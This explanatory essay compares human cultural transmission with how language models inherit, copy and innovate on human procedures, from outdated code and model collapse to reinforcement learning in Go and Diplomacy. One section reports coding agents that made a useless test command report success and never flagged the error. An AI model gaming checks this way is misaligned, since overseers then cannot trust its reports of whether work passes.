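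Computer code was especially influential. Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites popular with programmers, supplied ten times as many of the most influential documents as its share of the text would predict. However, *What Really Improves Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) found that pure code does not directly improve reasoning, and that earlier gains may have come from text that mixes code, ordinary language and mathematics. If so, models may learn more from a program when the text also explains it.

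A model can benefit from practising steps that come with no explanation. In *Procedural Pretraining* (2026), researchers trained small models first on the output of simple algorithms, such as sorting, and then on encyclopedia articles or Java programs. A little training on the algorithms' output improved what the models learned afterwards.

### Checking and backtracking

Pretraining also passes on general habits of problem-solving. *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues, 2025) compared two small models, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, on Countdown, a game in which players combine given numbers to reach a target. For example, 25, 30, 3 and 4 make 32 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Both models began with similarly low scores. After the same reinforcement learning, which makes behaviour more likely when it earns a higher score, Qwen reached about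 60% and Llama about 30%.

The researchers traced the difference to four habits: checking results, backtracking from a failed approach, setting subgoals, and working backwards from the target. Qwen showed these habits before reinforcement learning, but Llama mostly did not. After the researchers briefly trained Llama on worked examples containing the habits, it caught up with Qwen. Examples of the same length filled with placeholder tokens left it at 30% to 35%.

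Examples with wrong final answers worked as well as examples with right ones. Llama needed to learn to try something, check it and go back, and it could learn this from demonstrations where the checking hadn't led to a correct answer. That fits the idea that a procedure can spread even when it doesn't succeed. But in Countdown a program scored answers for correctness, so reinforcement learning could keep the habit where it helped. A model that copied the habit without any later scoring might check its work without catching any errors.

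Ordinary text contains few examples of these habits. Gandhi and colleagues examined 200,000 documents from collections of mathematical text and found little backtracking or checking even there, perhaps because people usually publish the solution and leave out the false starts. When the researchers trained Llama on 8.3 million tokens of web mathematics, selected for these habits and rewritten as questions, thoughts and answers, it again matched Qwen. Training it on a control set with few of the habits improved it little.

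Language models pick up the habit of reflecting on their own work even when their training text isn't specially selected for it. *Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* (2025) found that models trained on ordinary web text began to comment on mistakes and later to correct them, and did so more as pretraining went on. The habit was still rare in *From Emergence to Control* (2025), where a pretrained model reflected on its work in about 0.6% of its answers to a set of maths problems.

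Rarity matters because reinforcement learning can strengthen only what a model sometimes does. If training samples four attempts at each problem, as in the Countdown experiments, a habit that appears in 0.6% of attempts will show up at least once on only about 2.4% of problems. A habit that appears in 20% of attempts will show up at least once on 59% of problems.

A model can also have a habit without using it at the right time. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) compared pretrained models with versions trained further in reasoning. They built a hybrid in which the pretrained model wrote the text. Wherever the two versions disagreed about the next token, a signal from the reasoning version selected a type of step, such as checking, and the researchers shifted the pretrained model's internal activity towards it.

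For models that had learned to reason through reinforcement learning, the hybrid recovered about 76% of the improvement in maths scores, although the researchers nudged only 5% to 12% of tokens. For models that had learned from another model's worked solutions, it recovered about 11%. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mostly teaches a model when to use steps it already has, while learning from worked solutions adds new ones. However, the hybrid gets a lot of help from the finished reasoning model, which locates every disagreement for it. The low figure for worked solutions could also mean that the method missed steps that were already there.

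### Needless steps

A model that has learned to check its work may do so when checking is useless. *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (2026) found that opening an answer with "Okay" or "Alright" reliably set off backtracking, which came with longer answers and better results in maths. By default, the models backtracked on factual questions, where it hurt their performance, and backtracked too little on arithmetic with changed rules, where it would have helped.

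*Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* (2025) measured how much each written step of a model's reasoning affected its final answer. In Kimi-K2.6, a large model, about 35% of the steps had almost no effect. Most of these were intermediate calculations, but some were announcements that the model was checking itself. These steps resemble the useless poke that children copied in Horner and Whiten's experiment. The measurement doesn't show where they came from. They could be copied from the way people write out solutions, or they could be a product of later training.

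Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026) tested copying more directly in *Reading the Room*. They placed a newcomer model with two others that discussed difficult exam questions. The other two followed an arbitrary rule, such as including a certain symbol, and answered "No response" when the newcomer broke it. Nobody told the newcomer the rule. The researchers invented or adapted 48 such rules so that the newcomer could not rely on pretraining to work them out.

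A newcomer that only kept a record of past discussions hardly ever learned the rule, even when it ran on a powerful model. The researchers then added a component that studied the others' messages and edited the newcomer's replies to fit. This helped, but when each of the two others also had its own quirks, which nobody enforced, the newcomer copied the quirks along with the rule. The components that followed the rule best also copied the most quirks.

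In a further test, the researchers limited replies to 200 words, told the newcomer about the limit, and gave the others wordy quirks such as writing a sonnet before answering. Preschool children copy fewer useless actions when copying has a downside for them, according to a 2016 experiment that Wynn and colleagues cite. The models didn't adjust like this. For Gemma 4 31B, the strongest model for this purpose, the score on the questions and the rate of following the rule both fell by more than half.

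The comparison with children isn't quite fair. One of the editing components was instructed to make each reply consistent with the others' messages, which amounts to an instruction to copy. The components designed to notice which behaviour met with refusal copied fewer quirks, though still many. The 200-word limit may itself also make hard questions harder. And because the researchers chose rules that pretraining could not have taught, the experiment shows how models copy from their context, not what they absorbed in pretraining.

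Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023), in *Overthinking the Truth*, suggest a mechanism for this second kind of copying. They showed models examples with correct or incorrect answers and read predictions from successive layers of the network. The two sets of examples had similar effects in the early layers, but after a certain layer, accuracy fell steadily when the examples were incorrect. They identified components in the late layers that copy false information from the examples, and switching these off reduced the loss of accuracy.

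### Software instructions that have expired

Outdated software is a measurable case of a convention that no longer applies. Programmers use libraries of ready-made code by calling named functions, which the libraries' developers often replace. PyTorch, a machine learning library, replaced `torch.gels` with `torch.lstsq` in 2019, and replaced that with `torch.linalg.lstsq` in 2021. Text written before each change still recommends the old name.

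Wang, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Meet Library Evolution*, collected 145 cases from eight libraries in which a new function had replaced an old one, and asked seven models to complete 28,125 pieces of real code. When the surrounding code came from a program that used the old function, the models chose the old function 70% to 90% of the time. When it came from an up-to-date program, they did so 9% to 18% of the time. The old function is sometimes the right choice, since a program that runs on an old version of a library needs it. But a programmer who wants to modernise old code would get the wrong suggestion most of the time.

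Telling newer models which version of a library to use has not solved the problem. *LibEvoBench* (Cipollone, Titov and colleagues, 2026) tested models up to GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 29 versions of three libraries. Even the strongest models were 7 to 10 percentage points less accurate on functions that had changed between versions than on functions that had stayed the same. Stating the version in the request did not measurably improve accuracy, but supplying the relevant documentation raised it by 10 to 20 points. In most errors, the model used a real function that was the wrong one for the job. Where the error was in the details of a call, a persistent share of the calls would have been correct in another version.

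The models had to answer in one step, without looking anything up or reasoning first. Many programming tools now let a model do both, so the test probably overstates how many errors reach a finished program. Cipollone and colleagues reply that a model looks something up only when it recognises that something is missing. An old function often still runs, so nothing prompts the search, which is the same difficulty that critical social learners have with cassava.

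Even a model that has the new instructions may not apply them properly. In *When LLMs Lag Behind*, Ashik, Wang and colleagues (2026) described 270 library changes to 11 models, most of them older. The changes came after most of the models' pretraining data ended. Without full documentation, about 75% of the resulting programs at least tried to use the update, and about 43% of those ran. Full documentation raised the share that ran to about 66%. Only 16.4% of the failures to adopt an update, or about 4% of all programs, came from keeping to the old function. Most of the trouble came from leaving the update out or using it wrongly.

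Outdated instructions can also come from the user. Coding agents, which are models that edit and run software, read a file of project instructions before they start. Developers seldom update these files. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (2026) describes a team that changes how its programs report progress but leaves the old rule in the file. In tests on 40 projects, two agents followed the outdated file over the current code in most cases. Adding a sentence saying that the code takes precedence when the two disagree led them to follow the code in nine cases out of ten.

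*When Instruction Files Go Stale* (2026) shows how such an error can stay hidden. In 64 of 80 runs, an agent used an outdated test command that tested nothing. The agents shortened the command's output in a way that made the computer report success, and they never flagged an error. Yet they usually ran a working test later, and they fixed the original bug in nearly every run. The outdated step added work but did little harm, because the agents could check the program another way.

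### Inherited biases

People also keep using a familiar method when a simpler one would do, which psychologists call a mental set. In the classic demonstration, recounted in *Is your LLM trapped in a Mental Set?* (2025), people who had practised a complicated method of measuring out water with jugs went on using it for problems with an easy solution. *Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (2025) reports something similar in models given further training in reasoning. When the researchers altered a well-known puzzle, the models often fell back on the original solution, even though they were capable of following the new instructions.

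*Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) attributes such human-like errors mainly to pretraining, with some effect from finetuning. The study measured 32 cognitive biases in models that shared either the same pretraining or the same instruction finetuning, and repeated the finetuning with different random starting points. *Instructed to Bias* (2023), an earlier study of biases in models after instruction finetuning, had left their origin open but suggested that the finetuning data might contain similar questions and answers.

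A biased answer from a model doesn't prove that it reasons as people do. Psychologists have published their trick questions and the answers people usually give, so a model can learn the typical mistake as a fact about those questions. New questions with the same structure would be a better test of how the model reasons than famous ones.

### How a model's inheritance differs from a village's

A girl who learns to prepare cassava sees only the recipes that cooks near her still use, but abandoned recipes remain in written text. Suppose programmers write 10,000 programs a year, using an old function for the first eight years and a new one for the next two. A collection of all their programs would then contain 80,000 that use the old function and 20,000 that use the new one. A model that matched these shares would choose the old function 80% of the time, although nobody had used it in new work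 for two years.

People rarely clean up such records. Wang and colleagues cite a study in which developers eventually updated only 22% of outdated uses. A model is therefore in a worse position than the participants in Morgan's experiment who saw the choices of three generations at once and were slow to notice that the right answer had changed.

The most common way of writing about something can also differ from the most common way of doing it. *Instructed to Bias* cites a 2020 finding that pretrained models favour unusual actions over ordinary ones, because people tend to write about what is unusual. The number of villagers who follow a practice may at least reflect how well it served them, but in pretraining, a widely repeated account of a failed method has more influence than a single account of one that worked.

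These disadvantages are smaller than they look, because a model doesn't have to average everything it has learned. Its human prior is the set of probabilities it gives to different ways of doing a task after learning from human examples and before reinforcement learning, and these probabilities depend on the request. In Wang's study, the surrounding code greatly changed the models' choice. Text also contains judgments about methods, such as complaints, corrections and answers that readers have marked as helpful, so a model can learn which methods people praise. This is a form of selective retention, but it passes on the writers' opinions of what worked, which can be wrong, as they were about bloodletting.

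Other parts of the comparison fail altogether. Children may copy useless actions for social reasons, and *Imitation versus Innovation* (2023) points out that even young children's imitation depends on goals and an understanding of causes. Pretraining has no goal other than prediction, so a model's copying needs no social explanation. A model's mistakes can also affect more people. Henrich's Tukanoan mother endangers one family when she shortens the recipe, and her neighbours' bread remains available for comparison, whereas millions of people may use the same model and encounter the same outdated habit.

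A model can also learn reasons for a procedure that the people who follow it may not know. For example, it can learn from Dufour's published measurements how much cyanide each stage of cassava processing removes. It is less likely to learn how wet the dough should feel, because the women who know that had no need to write it down.

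## Do language models only pass on what people know? 2021 to 2026

In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), the linguist Emily Bender, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and colleagues described language models as systems that string words together according to probability, without reference to meaning. Their description implied that a model couldn't have worked out what each step of a cassava recipe removes if Dufour had never published her measurements.

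The psychologist Alison Gopnik takes a kinder view that leads to a similar answer. She thinks of language models as cultural technologies, tools that change how people pass knowledge to one another, as writing, print and libraries did. Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik (2023) write in *Transmission Versus Truth, Imitation Versus Innovation* that people find out about the world by observing it, acting on it, and building theories that they drop when the evidence goes against them. People also pass on what others believe, whether or not it is true, and overimitation shows how faithfully they can do this without understanding causes. They argue that training a model to predict text makes it very good at passing on what people have written, but that nothing in that training rewards finding out about the world.

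This thesis combines two claims. The first is that models transmit culture, which few people dispute and the previous section's evidence supports. The second is that models can't innovate, or can do so only feebly. This claim needs separate evidence, because transmitting knowledge doesn't rule out innovation. A mathematics professor, for example, passes on what her teachers knew and also proves new theorems.

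### Drawing a circle with a teapot

Yiu and colleagues asked people and models to solve problems without the usual tool, such as drawing a circle without a compass. The choices for drawing the circle were a ruler, which is associated with compasses but doesn't help here; a teapot, which has a round bottom to trace; and a stove, which is irrelevant. For comparison, they also asked which object goes best with a compass, expecting the answer to be the ruler.

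| Who answered | Chose the associated object when asked what goes together | Chose the useful object when asked to solve the problem |
|---|---|---|
| Adults | 85% | 96% |
| Children aged 3 to 7 | 88% | 85% |
| GPT-4 | 83% | 76% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 73% | 59% |
| Claude (2023) | 70% | 58% |
| FLAN-T5 | 75% | 46% |
| text-davinci-003 | 60% | 9% |

Random guessing would score 33%, so text-davinci-003 was not just guessing. It kept choosing the ruler because rulers and compasses turn up together in text. This is good evidence that closely associated objects are not always useful substitutes for each other. But it is only weak evidence of a limit on what models can do, because GPT-4 did much better than OpenAI's older models and came within ten percentage points of the children. Yiu and colleagues pointed out that GPT-4 had also learned from images and from people's ratings of its answers, so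 it was unclear what caused the improvement.

They also tested whether models could discover a new cause. A machine lit up when someone put certain blocks on it or, in some versions, a combination of blocks. Four-year-olds worked out the rule by trying things. The researchers then described the children's trials in words to several language models, which failed to infer the rule. Some models cited the team's earlier articles about the machine as the source of their answers. This illustrates the thesis but is also a reason to distrust the test.

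### Prices, card catalogues and averages

Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025), in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, extended the comparison to markets and bureaucracies. A price summarises what many buyers and sellers know, and leaves most of it out. A language model does something similar with text. They expected a model to be most accurate in common situations and least accurate in rare or new ones, because its training rewards average accuracy. They also thought that models might help people connect distant fields.

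Farrell and Shalizi (2026), in *AI as Social Technology*, call it a category error to see language models as self-motivated agents in the making. They add that a model may give no sign that it has left familiar territory.

The statistician Cosma Shalizi had made the same point a year earlier in *On Feral Library Card Catalogs, or, Aware of All Internet Traditions* (2025), which compares fear of uncontrollable language models to nightmares about card catalogues going feral. He borrowed a distinction from the historian Jacques Barzun between intelligence, which dies with its owner, and intellect, which is intelligence that a community has stored in habits and conventions. For example, millions of people who could never have invented the alphabet have learned it. Shalizi thinks models offer stored intellect but no creative intelligence. His account is close to inherited deliberation, with models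 as a new way to access what the community has stored.

But a model that only reproduces the patterns in its training text can still produce a text nobody has written. Suppose a proof has 20 steps, with ten moves a competent writer could choose at each. That allows 10²⁰ sequences, and every move might be in a textbook even though the right sequence is not. So the argument from average accuracy shows that discoveries should be unlikely on any one attempt, not that they are impossible.

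### Open problems in mathematics

Mathematics is a good place to look for machine innovation because a proof is right or wrong and people publish the ones they find, but a known result can still be mistaken for a discovery. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, a manager at OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved problems posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*, in The Decoder, reports that the model had found existing papers. This was a very good literature search, but the solutions weren't new. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that listed the problems as open, explained that "open" meant only that he didn't know of a solution.

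Within a year, the research institute Epoch AI set a stricter test. It asked Bloom to choose important and difficult problems from the 652 still unsolved on his site. He chose 68, none of which had a known solution in August 2026. Models had to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. They had no internet access, only an offline collection of 476,000 mathematics papers dated up to 2022. Each model got one attempt per problem, with a budget of 300 dollars and 72 hours.

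According to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems, and four other leading models solved none. With larger budgets and repeated attempts, Astra solved five, at a total cost of more than $220,000. It disproved one of them in all six attempts, so luck does not explain that result. On October 29, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) listed 17 of the 68 as solved, many of them by proofs that OpenAI had released that month. The list includes solutions by people, so models may not account for all 17.

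Astra can't have copied these five proofs, because its training text didn't contain them. This refutes the claim that systems built on language models can't produce new knowledge, at least in mathematics. The success rate is still low, and requiring proofs in Lean lowers it further. An earlier OpenAI proof about one Erdős problem took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical prose and 1.2 million lines in Lean, mainly because the Lean version had to derive an established result that the paper could cite.

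### The 722 manuscripts

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems or groups of problems, written largely by an unreleased model. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) and later reports describe how the company withdrew three the next day because a sign error in one affected the other two. According to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*, the company also revised 14 others.

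Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (late November 2026) reports that about 42% of the main results have a Lean proof. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the manuscripts to prove correct or fixable, but worries about the more than half without such a proof. Until someone checks those, the claim of "hundreds of solved problems" is only partly verified.

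The model tackled about 4,000 problems, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. If each of the 372 groups answers one of them, it succeeded on roughly 9%. Sutherland wants OpenAI to also name the problems the model failed on. Knowing the total keeps readers from making the mistake that listeners make about diviners, whose failures nobody mentions, but mathematicians still can't see which kinds of problem the model fails on.

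When a computer checks a Lean proof, it confirms that the proof establishes a formal statement, but a person still has to confirm that this statement expresses the original problem. A team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge examined OpenAI's September solution to a problem about the equations of fluid flow and found that the Lean proof did not match the written paper. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution, but a different one from the paper's. OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs.

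Some of these proofs are causally opaque in a new way. OpenAI also claimed to have proved that Yang-Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four known forces, rests on sound mathematical foundations. The written proof runs to 1,147 pages. A committee of five physicists checked that the Lean version addressed the right problem and was satisfied, but the physicists wrote that they "do not claim to fully understand" the written proof. Like Tukanoan cooks, they were trusting a procedure they could not explain. But Lean shows at once whether the logic holds, whereas it takes years to find out whether a cassava recipe works.

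### Whose idea was it?

A new theorem can still rest on borrowed ideas. In August 2026 OpenAI announced ten advances by an early version of Astra, and experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them. The Yang-Mills proof builds on techniques that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. The physicist Edward Witten, who helped write the official statement of the problem, said in Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* that ten Balabans would have finished the job by the 1990s. He still called the result a "very important milestone".

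The mathematical physicist Peter Woit is much harsher. He argues in *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* that the official statement explicitly excludes this weak kind of existence proof unless other properties come with it. After the full text appeared, he wrote in *The Shepherds Release the Flock* that he saw few of the new ideas the subject needs. If he is right, the system finished a programme whose main ideas already existed. That would still count as innovation by the standard people apply to one another, since most mathematicians spend their careers extending other people's methods, but of a less impressive kind.

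An AI solution to an earlier Erdős problem is better evidence of original ideas. According to Quanta Magazine, it used a branch of mathematics that nobody had successfully applied to that problem, and within days related techniques had solved other important problems. Farrell and colleagues had suggested that models might find connections of this sort, although they imagined people using the models as maps.

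In other cases it is harder to say who discovered what. In September 2026 Anthropic credited its model Claude with helping to discover an enzyme system. A research group in Copenhagen said the discovery was not new, since it had been studying the system and had shared its findings with the model. There is a similar dispute over the fluid-flow problem. According to Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, two mathematicians who had been working on the problem, alleged that OpenAI had accessed their data and used their ideas, which the company denies.

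Epoch could rule out borrowing from recent papers by fixing in advance what the model could read, but nobody can do that afterward. To settle such a dispute, outsiders would need a dated record of everything people told the model and of what it produced beforehand.

### What the thesis's defenders can say

The best reply from Yiu, Farrell and their colleagues is that they never claimed every artificial system could only pass on what people know. Yiu and colleagues wrote in 2023 that systems that act and learn from the results might come closer to truth-seeking, though the ones they tested did poorly. Farrell and colleagues saw no reason in principle why an artificial system couldn't seek truth. A model that writes a proof, submits it to the proof checker Lean, reads the error and tries again has a source of correction outside its training text, much as someone improving a spear can test it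 on deer.

A rough calculation shows how much a checker adds. Suppose a proof needs 20 steps and the model has a 50% chance of getting each one right. About one attempt in a million will succeed, so a million attempts have roughly a 60% chance of including a complete proof. The checker lets a computer find that proof among the failures, where it would otherwise be lost. This is a fast version of what Campbell called blind variation and selective retention.

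What the model learned from people matters too. If its human prior gives it a 70% chance at each step, one attempt in about 1,250 succeeds, and the search becomes more than 800 times shorter. Transmission therefore makes innovation affordable. (Real systems also correct themselves partway through, so neither figure describes Astra.)

Defenders can also point to human help. Bloom chose the 68 problems, generations of mathematicians had made them precise enough to attempt, and people worked with Astra to turn its ten August arguments into manuscripts. But this help may be shrinking. Several mathematicians told Scientific American that some questions in the October release were so specific, or so contrary to what experts believed, that they doubted anyone at OpenAI had thought of them and suspected the model had posed them itself. OpenAI did not reply on this point, so the suspicion is unconfirmed.

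The reply saves the 2023 argument about learning from text alone by conceding much of what a reader would take "cultural technology" to mean. Farrell and colleagues wrote that language models are no more like intelligent agents than library card catalogues are, but attaching a proof checker to a card catalogue wouldn't enable it to disprove conjectures. Human mathematicians also rely on colleagues to frame problems and catch errors, and people don't conclude from this that mathematicians only pass on what others know.

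The thesis still looks strong where nothing can check the answer quickly. A model could suggest a shorter cassava recipe in seconds, but no program can check whether it damages people's nerves. Singh's theory makes the same division in human culture, between spears, which people can test quickly, and rain magic, which they can't. The results so far come from problems where answers can be checked quickly, so they aren't evidence about the other kind.

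### When models learn from model output

If models are a new way of passing on culture, it matters what happens when they learn from text written by other models. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024), Ilia Shumailov and colleagues trained a small language model on Wikipedia text, trained the next version on what the first one wrote, and so on. By the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval church building produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

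Rare things disappear first, so the early stage of the process is less absurd and harder to notice. If one recipe in a collection of 1,000 includes a certain step, and a model learns exactly how often the step appears and writes 1,000 new recipes, the chance that none of them includes it is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. If each later model learns only from the previous model's recipes, none can learn the step once it is missing.

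| Recipes with the step at the start | Step gone after 1 generation | Gone after 5 generations | Gone after 10 generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 37% | 73% | 84% |
| 10 in 1,000 | Almost never | 4% | 18% |
| 100 in 1,000 | Almost never | Almost never | Almost never |

In this example, the rare step disappears by chance alone, since no model favours common recipes or makes a mistake. It would disappear sooner if the models favoured typical answers. Small groups of people can also lose rare skills, though in Henrich's model this happens because learners fall short of the expert.

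Most developers don't throw away the old text, however. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues made this objection in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024). They compared replacing the data in each generation with adding new model output to everything collected before, and found that adding avoids the collapse. In a simple case that they worked out mathematically, each generation introduces an error of size $v$. If the data are replaced, the errors add up to $nv$ after $n$ generations. If they accumulate, the newest output is an ever smaller part of the pile, and the total is

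$$v\left(1 + \frac{1}{4} + \frac{1}{9} + \dots + \frac{1}{n^2}\right),$$

which never exceeds about $1.65v$. After ten generations that is $1.55v$ instead of $10v$.

Fresh human writing also helps. In the recipe example, suppose that cooks write a tenth of each new collection, and that one cook in a thousand still uses the rare step. In the long run, the step is missing from about two thirds of the collections, but it keeps coming back. If cooks write half of each collection, it is missing from about 42%, not much more than the 37% for collections written entirely by people. So a modest supply of human text prevents permanent loss, provided some people still know the step and write it down.

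Checking the output is another protection. A proof that Lean has checked is safer to learn from than an unchecked essay, even though a model wrote both. By that standard, developers could train on the verified part of OpenAI's October release with some confidence but should be wary of the rest.

### When people stop writing things down

People may write less of that fresh material if a model answers their questions. In *AI and the Problem of Knowledge Collapse*, Andrew Peterson models a community whose members choose between the full range of sources and an AI summary that takes less effort to use but leans towards the most common views. If too many choose the summary, public knowledge narrows. Peterson notes that people, unlike models, can choose to look for unusual knowledge when they expect it to be worth the effort. But someone who has read only the summaries may not know what there is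 to look for.

Some evidence suggests that people have started to write less. Maria del Rio-Chanona and colleagues, in *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms* (2024), studied Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer one another's questions. Within six months of ChatGPT's release, activity on Stack Overflow had fallen by about a quarter compared with similar sites where people had less access to ChatGPT or less use for it. Stack Overflow belongs to Stack Exchange, whose pages were very influential in Ruis and colleagues' study. Models are therefore reducing the supply of a kind of text that made them useful.

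If people only copy and add nothing new, they could end up like Rogers' snerdwumps. Enquist's critical social learners avoid this by correcting copied answers that fail. People who use a language model often notice when its answer fails, at least with software, but they may fix the problem in a private conversation. Suppose a library changes and 100 programmers run into the same error. If one spends two hours solving it and posts the solution, and the other 99 each spend five minutes reading the post, they use about ten hours in total. If each solves it privately, they use 200. A model that looks up the new documentation could reduce both figures, but the solution would still not be public unless somebody posted it.

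## Reinforcement learning and the procedures learned from people, 2016 to 2026

In reinforcement learning, a system tries things itself and keeps what works, so it doesn't have to wait for a programmer to post a solution. The board game Go was an early test of whether such a system still needs what people know. Two players place stones on a 19 by 19 grid, and each tries to surround more territory than the other. People have played Go for thousands of years and teach one another joseki, standard sequences of moves for the corners of the board. A player can use these inherited procedures long before she can explain each move.

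The company DeepMind first trained the neural network of its Go program, AlphaGo, to predict the moves of human experts, then improved it through reinforcement learning. In March 2016 a version of AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, by four games to one.

*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, describes AlphaGo's 2017 successor, AlphaGo Zero, which was given the rules but no human games. It began by playing at random against itself. In each position its network suggested moves and estimated who was winning, and a search used both to look ahead and pick a better move. The network then learned to predict the search's choices and the winner of the game, which made the next search stronger.

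After three days of training and 4.9 million games, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol. A larger version of Zero, trained for 40 days, beat AlphaGo Master by 89 games to 11. Master had learned from human games first, and had won all 60 of its online games against top professionals.

Zero found several human joseki during training. After ten hours, the corner sequence it played most often was a weak one. After 47 hours, the most common was one that professionals also play, but Zero later played a previously unknown variation more often. It was slow to learn ladders, a way of chasing stones across the board that human players learn early.

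The rediscovery is good evidence that centuries of play had selected strong moves, since a program that had never seen them arrived at the same ones. The later change suggests that players had also settled on some moves that were good but not the best, like Alchian's grasshopper at the top of its rock.

To see what human games contribute, the researchers trained a second network of the same design only to predict experts' moves. It played better than Zero at first and remained better at predicting professionals' moves, but Zero was beating it within 24 hours of training. This comparison isolates the effect of human games better than the match against Master does, because Master also relied on hand-designed features.

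Silver and Hassabis (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero*, wrote that the program was "no longer constrained by the limits of human knowledge". It still needed trials like those that produced such knowledge, and it ran them itself by playing 4.9 million games. A person playing one game an hour, day and night, would take about 560 years to do the same. Zero could do it in three days because Go has exact rules, a computer can simulate it perfectly, and every game has a winner. A cook trying to learn how cassava bread affects people's nerves has none of these advantages.

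### A penalty for leaving the human prior

Language models start from human text, and developers often want reinforcement learning to improve a model without destroying what it learned there. One common recipe penalises the model for moving away from its human prior. Let $\pi_0(x)$ be the probability that the prior gives to an output $x$, $\pi(x)$ the probability that the trained model gives to it, and $r(x)$ the reward. Training then tries to make

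$$E_{\pi}[r(x)] - \beta \sum_x \pi(x)\ln\frac{\pi(x)}{\pi_0(x)}$$

as large as possible. The sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. It is zero when the model behaves exactly like its prior, and it grows as the model favours things the prior made rare. The number $\beta$ sets how much reward the model needs to gain before a departure is worthwhile.

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, show that the best policy under this objective is

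$$\pi^*(x) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_0(x)\,e^{r(x)/\beta},$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. The prior works like a belief that someone holds before seeing any evidence, and the reward works like the evidence. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026), which repeats the proof, calls it a known result that is mathematically the same as the justification for a standard method of approximate statistical inference.

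A case with two options makes the formula easier to follow. Suppose a model can do a task in the usual way or take a shortcut that its prior chooses 1% of the time, and the shortcut earns 1 more. If the trained model takes the shortcut with probability $p$, the quantity to maximise is

$$p - \beta\left[p\ln\frac{p}{0.01} + (1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{0.99}\right],$$

and it peaks where

$$\frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{0.01}{0.99}\,e^{1/\beta}.$$

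The reward multiplies the odds of the shortcut by $e^{1/\beta}$, whatever the odds were before.

| How often the prior takes the shortcut | β = 1 | β = 0.2 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 54% | 98% | over 99% |
| 1% | 3% | 60% | over 99% |
| 0.1% | 0.3% | 13% | 96% |
| One time in a million | almost never | almost never | 2% |

A model that always took the 1% shortcut would incur a penalty of $4.6\beta$, because $\ln 100$ is about 4.6. For a gain of 1, the penalty would be 4.6 at $\beta = 1$ but only 0.46 at $\beta = 0.1$. Lowering $\beta$ can therefore turn a habit that people seldom show into the model's normal behaviour. A shortcut that is rare enough in human text stays rare for longer, which is one reason the choice of pretraining data matters.

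Real training may not reach the ideal result that the formula gives. In experiments that Korbak and colleagues cite, reward rose roughly with the square root of the distance from the prior, so doubling the gain required moving four times as far. They admit that their theory doesn't yet explain this. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) adds that explicit penalties often make little difference compared with stopping training once the model has moved a certain distance.

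### Partners who expect human conventions

Playing in ways that people found strange did not hurt AlphaGo Zero at Go, but it might hurt a program in a cooperative game, where partners have to understand it. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022) point out in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* that a program which learned a cooperative game with free conversation by playing only itself would almost certainly not end up speaking English.

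Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players fight over a map of Europe and give their orders at the same time. Only one can win outright, but hardly anyone gets far without help. In the "no-press" version players can't talk, so they signal through their moves. Suppose people treat a certain early move as an offer of peace. Copies of a self-taught program might all treat it as a threat and use some other move to offer peace, so they would cooperate well with one another but badly with people.

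An earlier program, DORA, learned from scratch like AlphaGo Zero. It was superhuman in a two-player version of Diplomacy, where players have nobody to cooperate with, but did poorly in the full game against anyone except itself. Bakhtin and colleagues therefore trained their program, Diplodocus, with a penalty of the same form as the one above, which keeps it close to a network that imitates human players. They tested it and other programs against a mixed field of earlier programs. With seven players, an even share of the score is about 14%.

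| Program | Use of human games | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | Penalty for departing from human play throughout training | 28% |
| DNVI | Human play as a starting point, with no penalty afterwards | 15% |
| DORA | None | 13% |

DNVI started with habits learned from human players but drifted away from them, and it did hardly better than a program that never had them. As training went on, DNVI and DORA both became worse at predicting human players' moves, while Diplodocus-High improved its score and still predicted them well.

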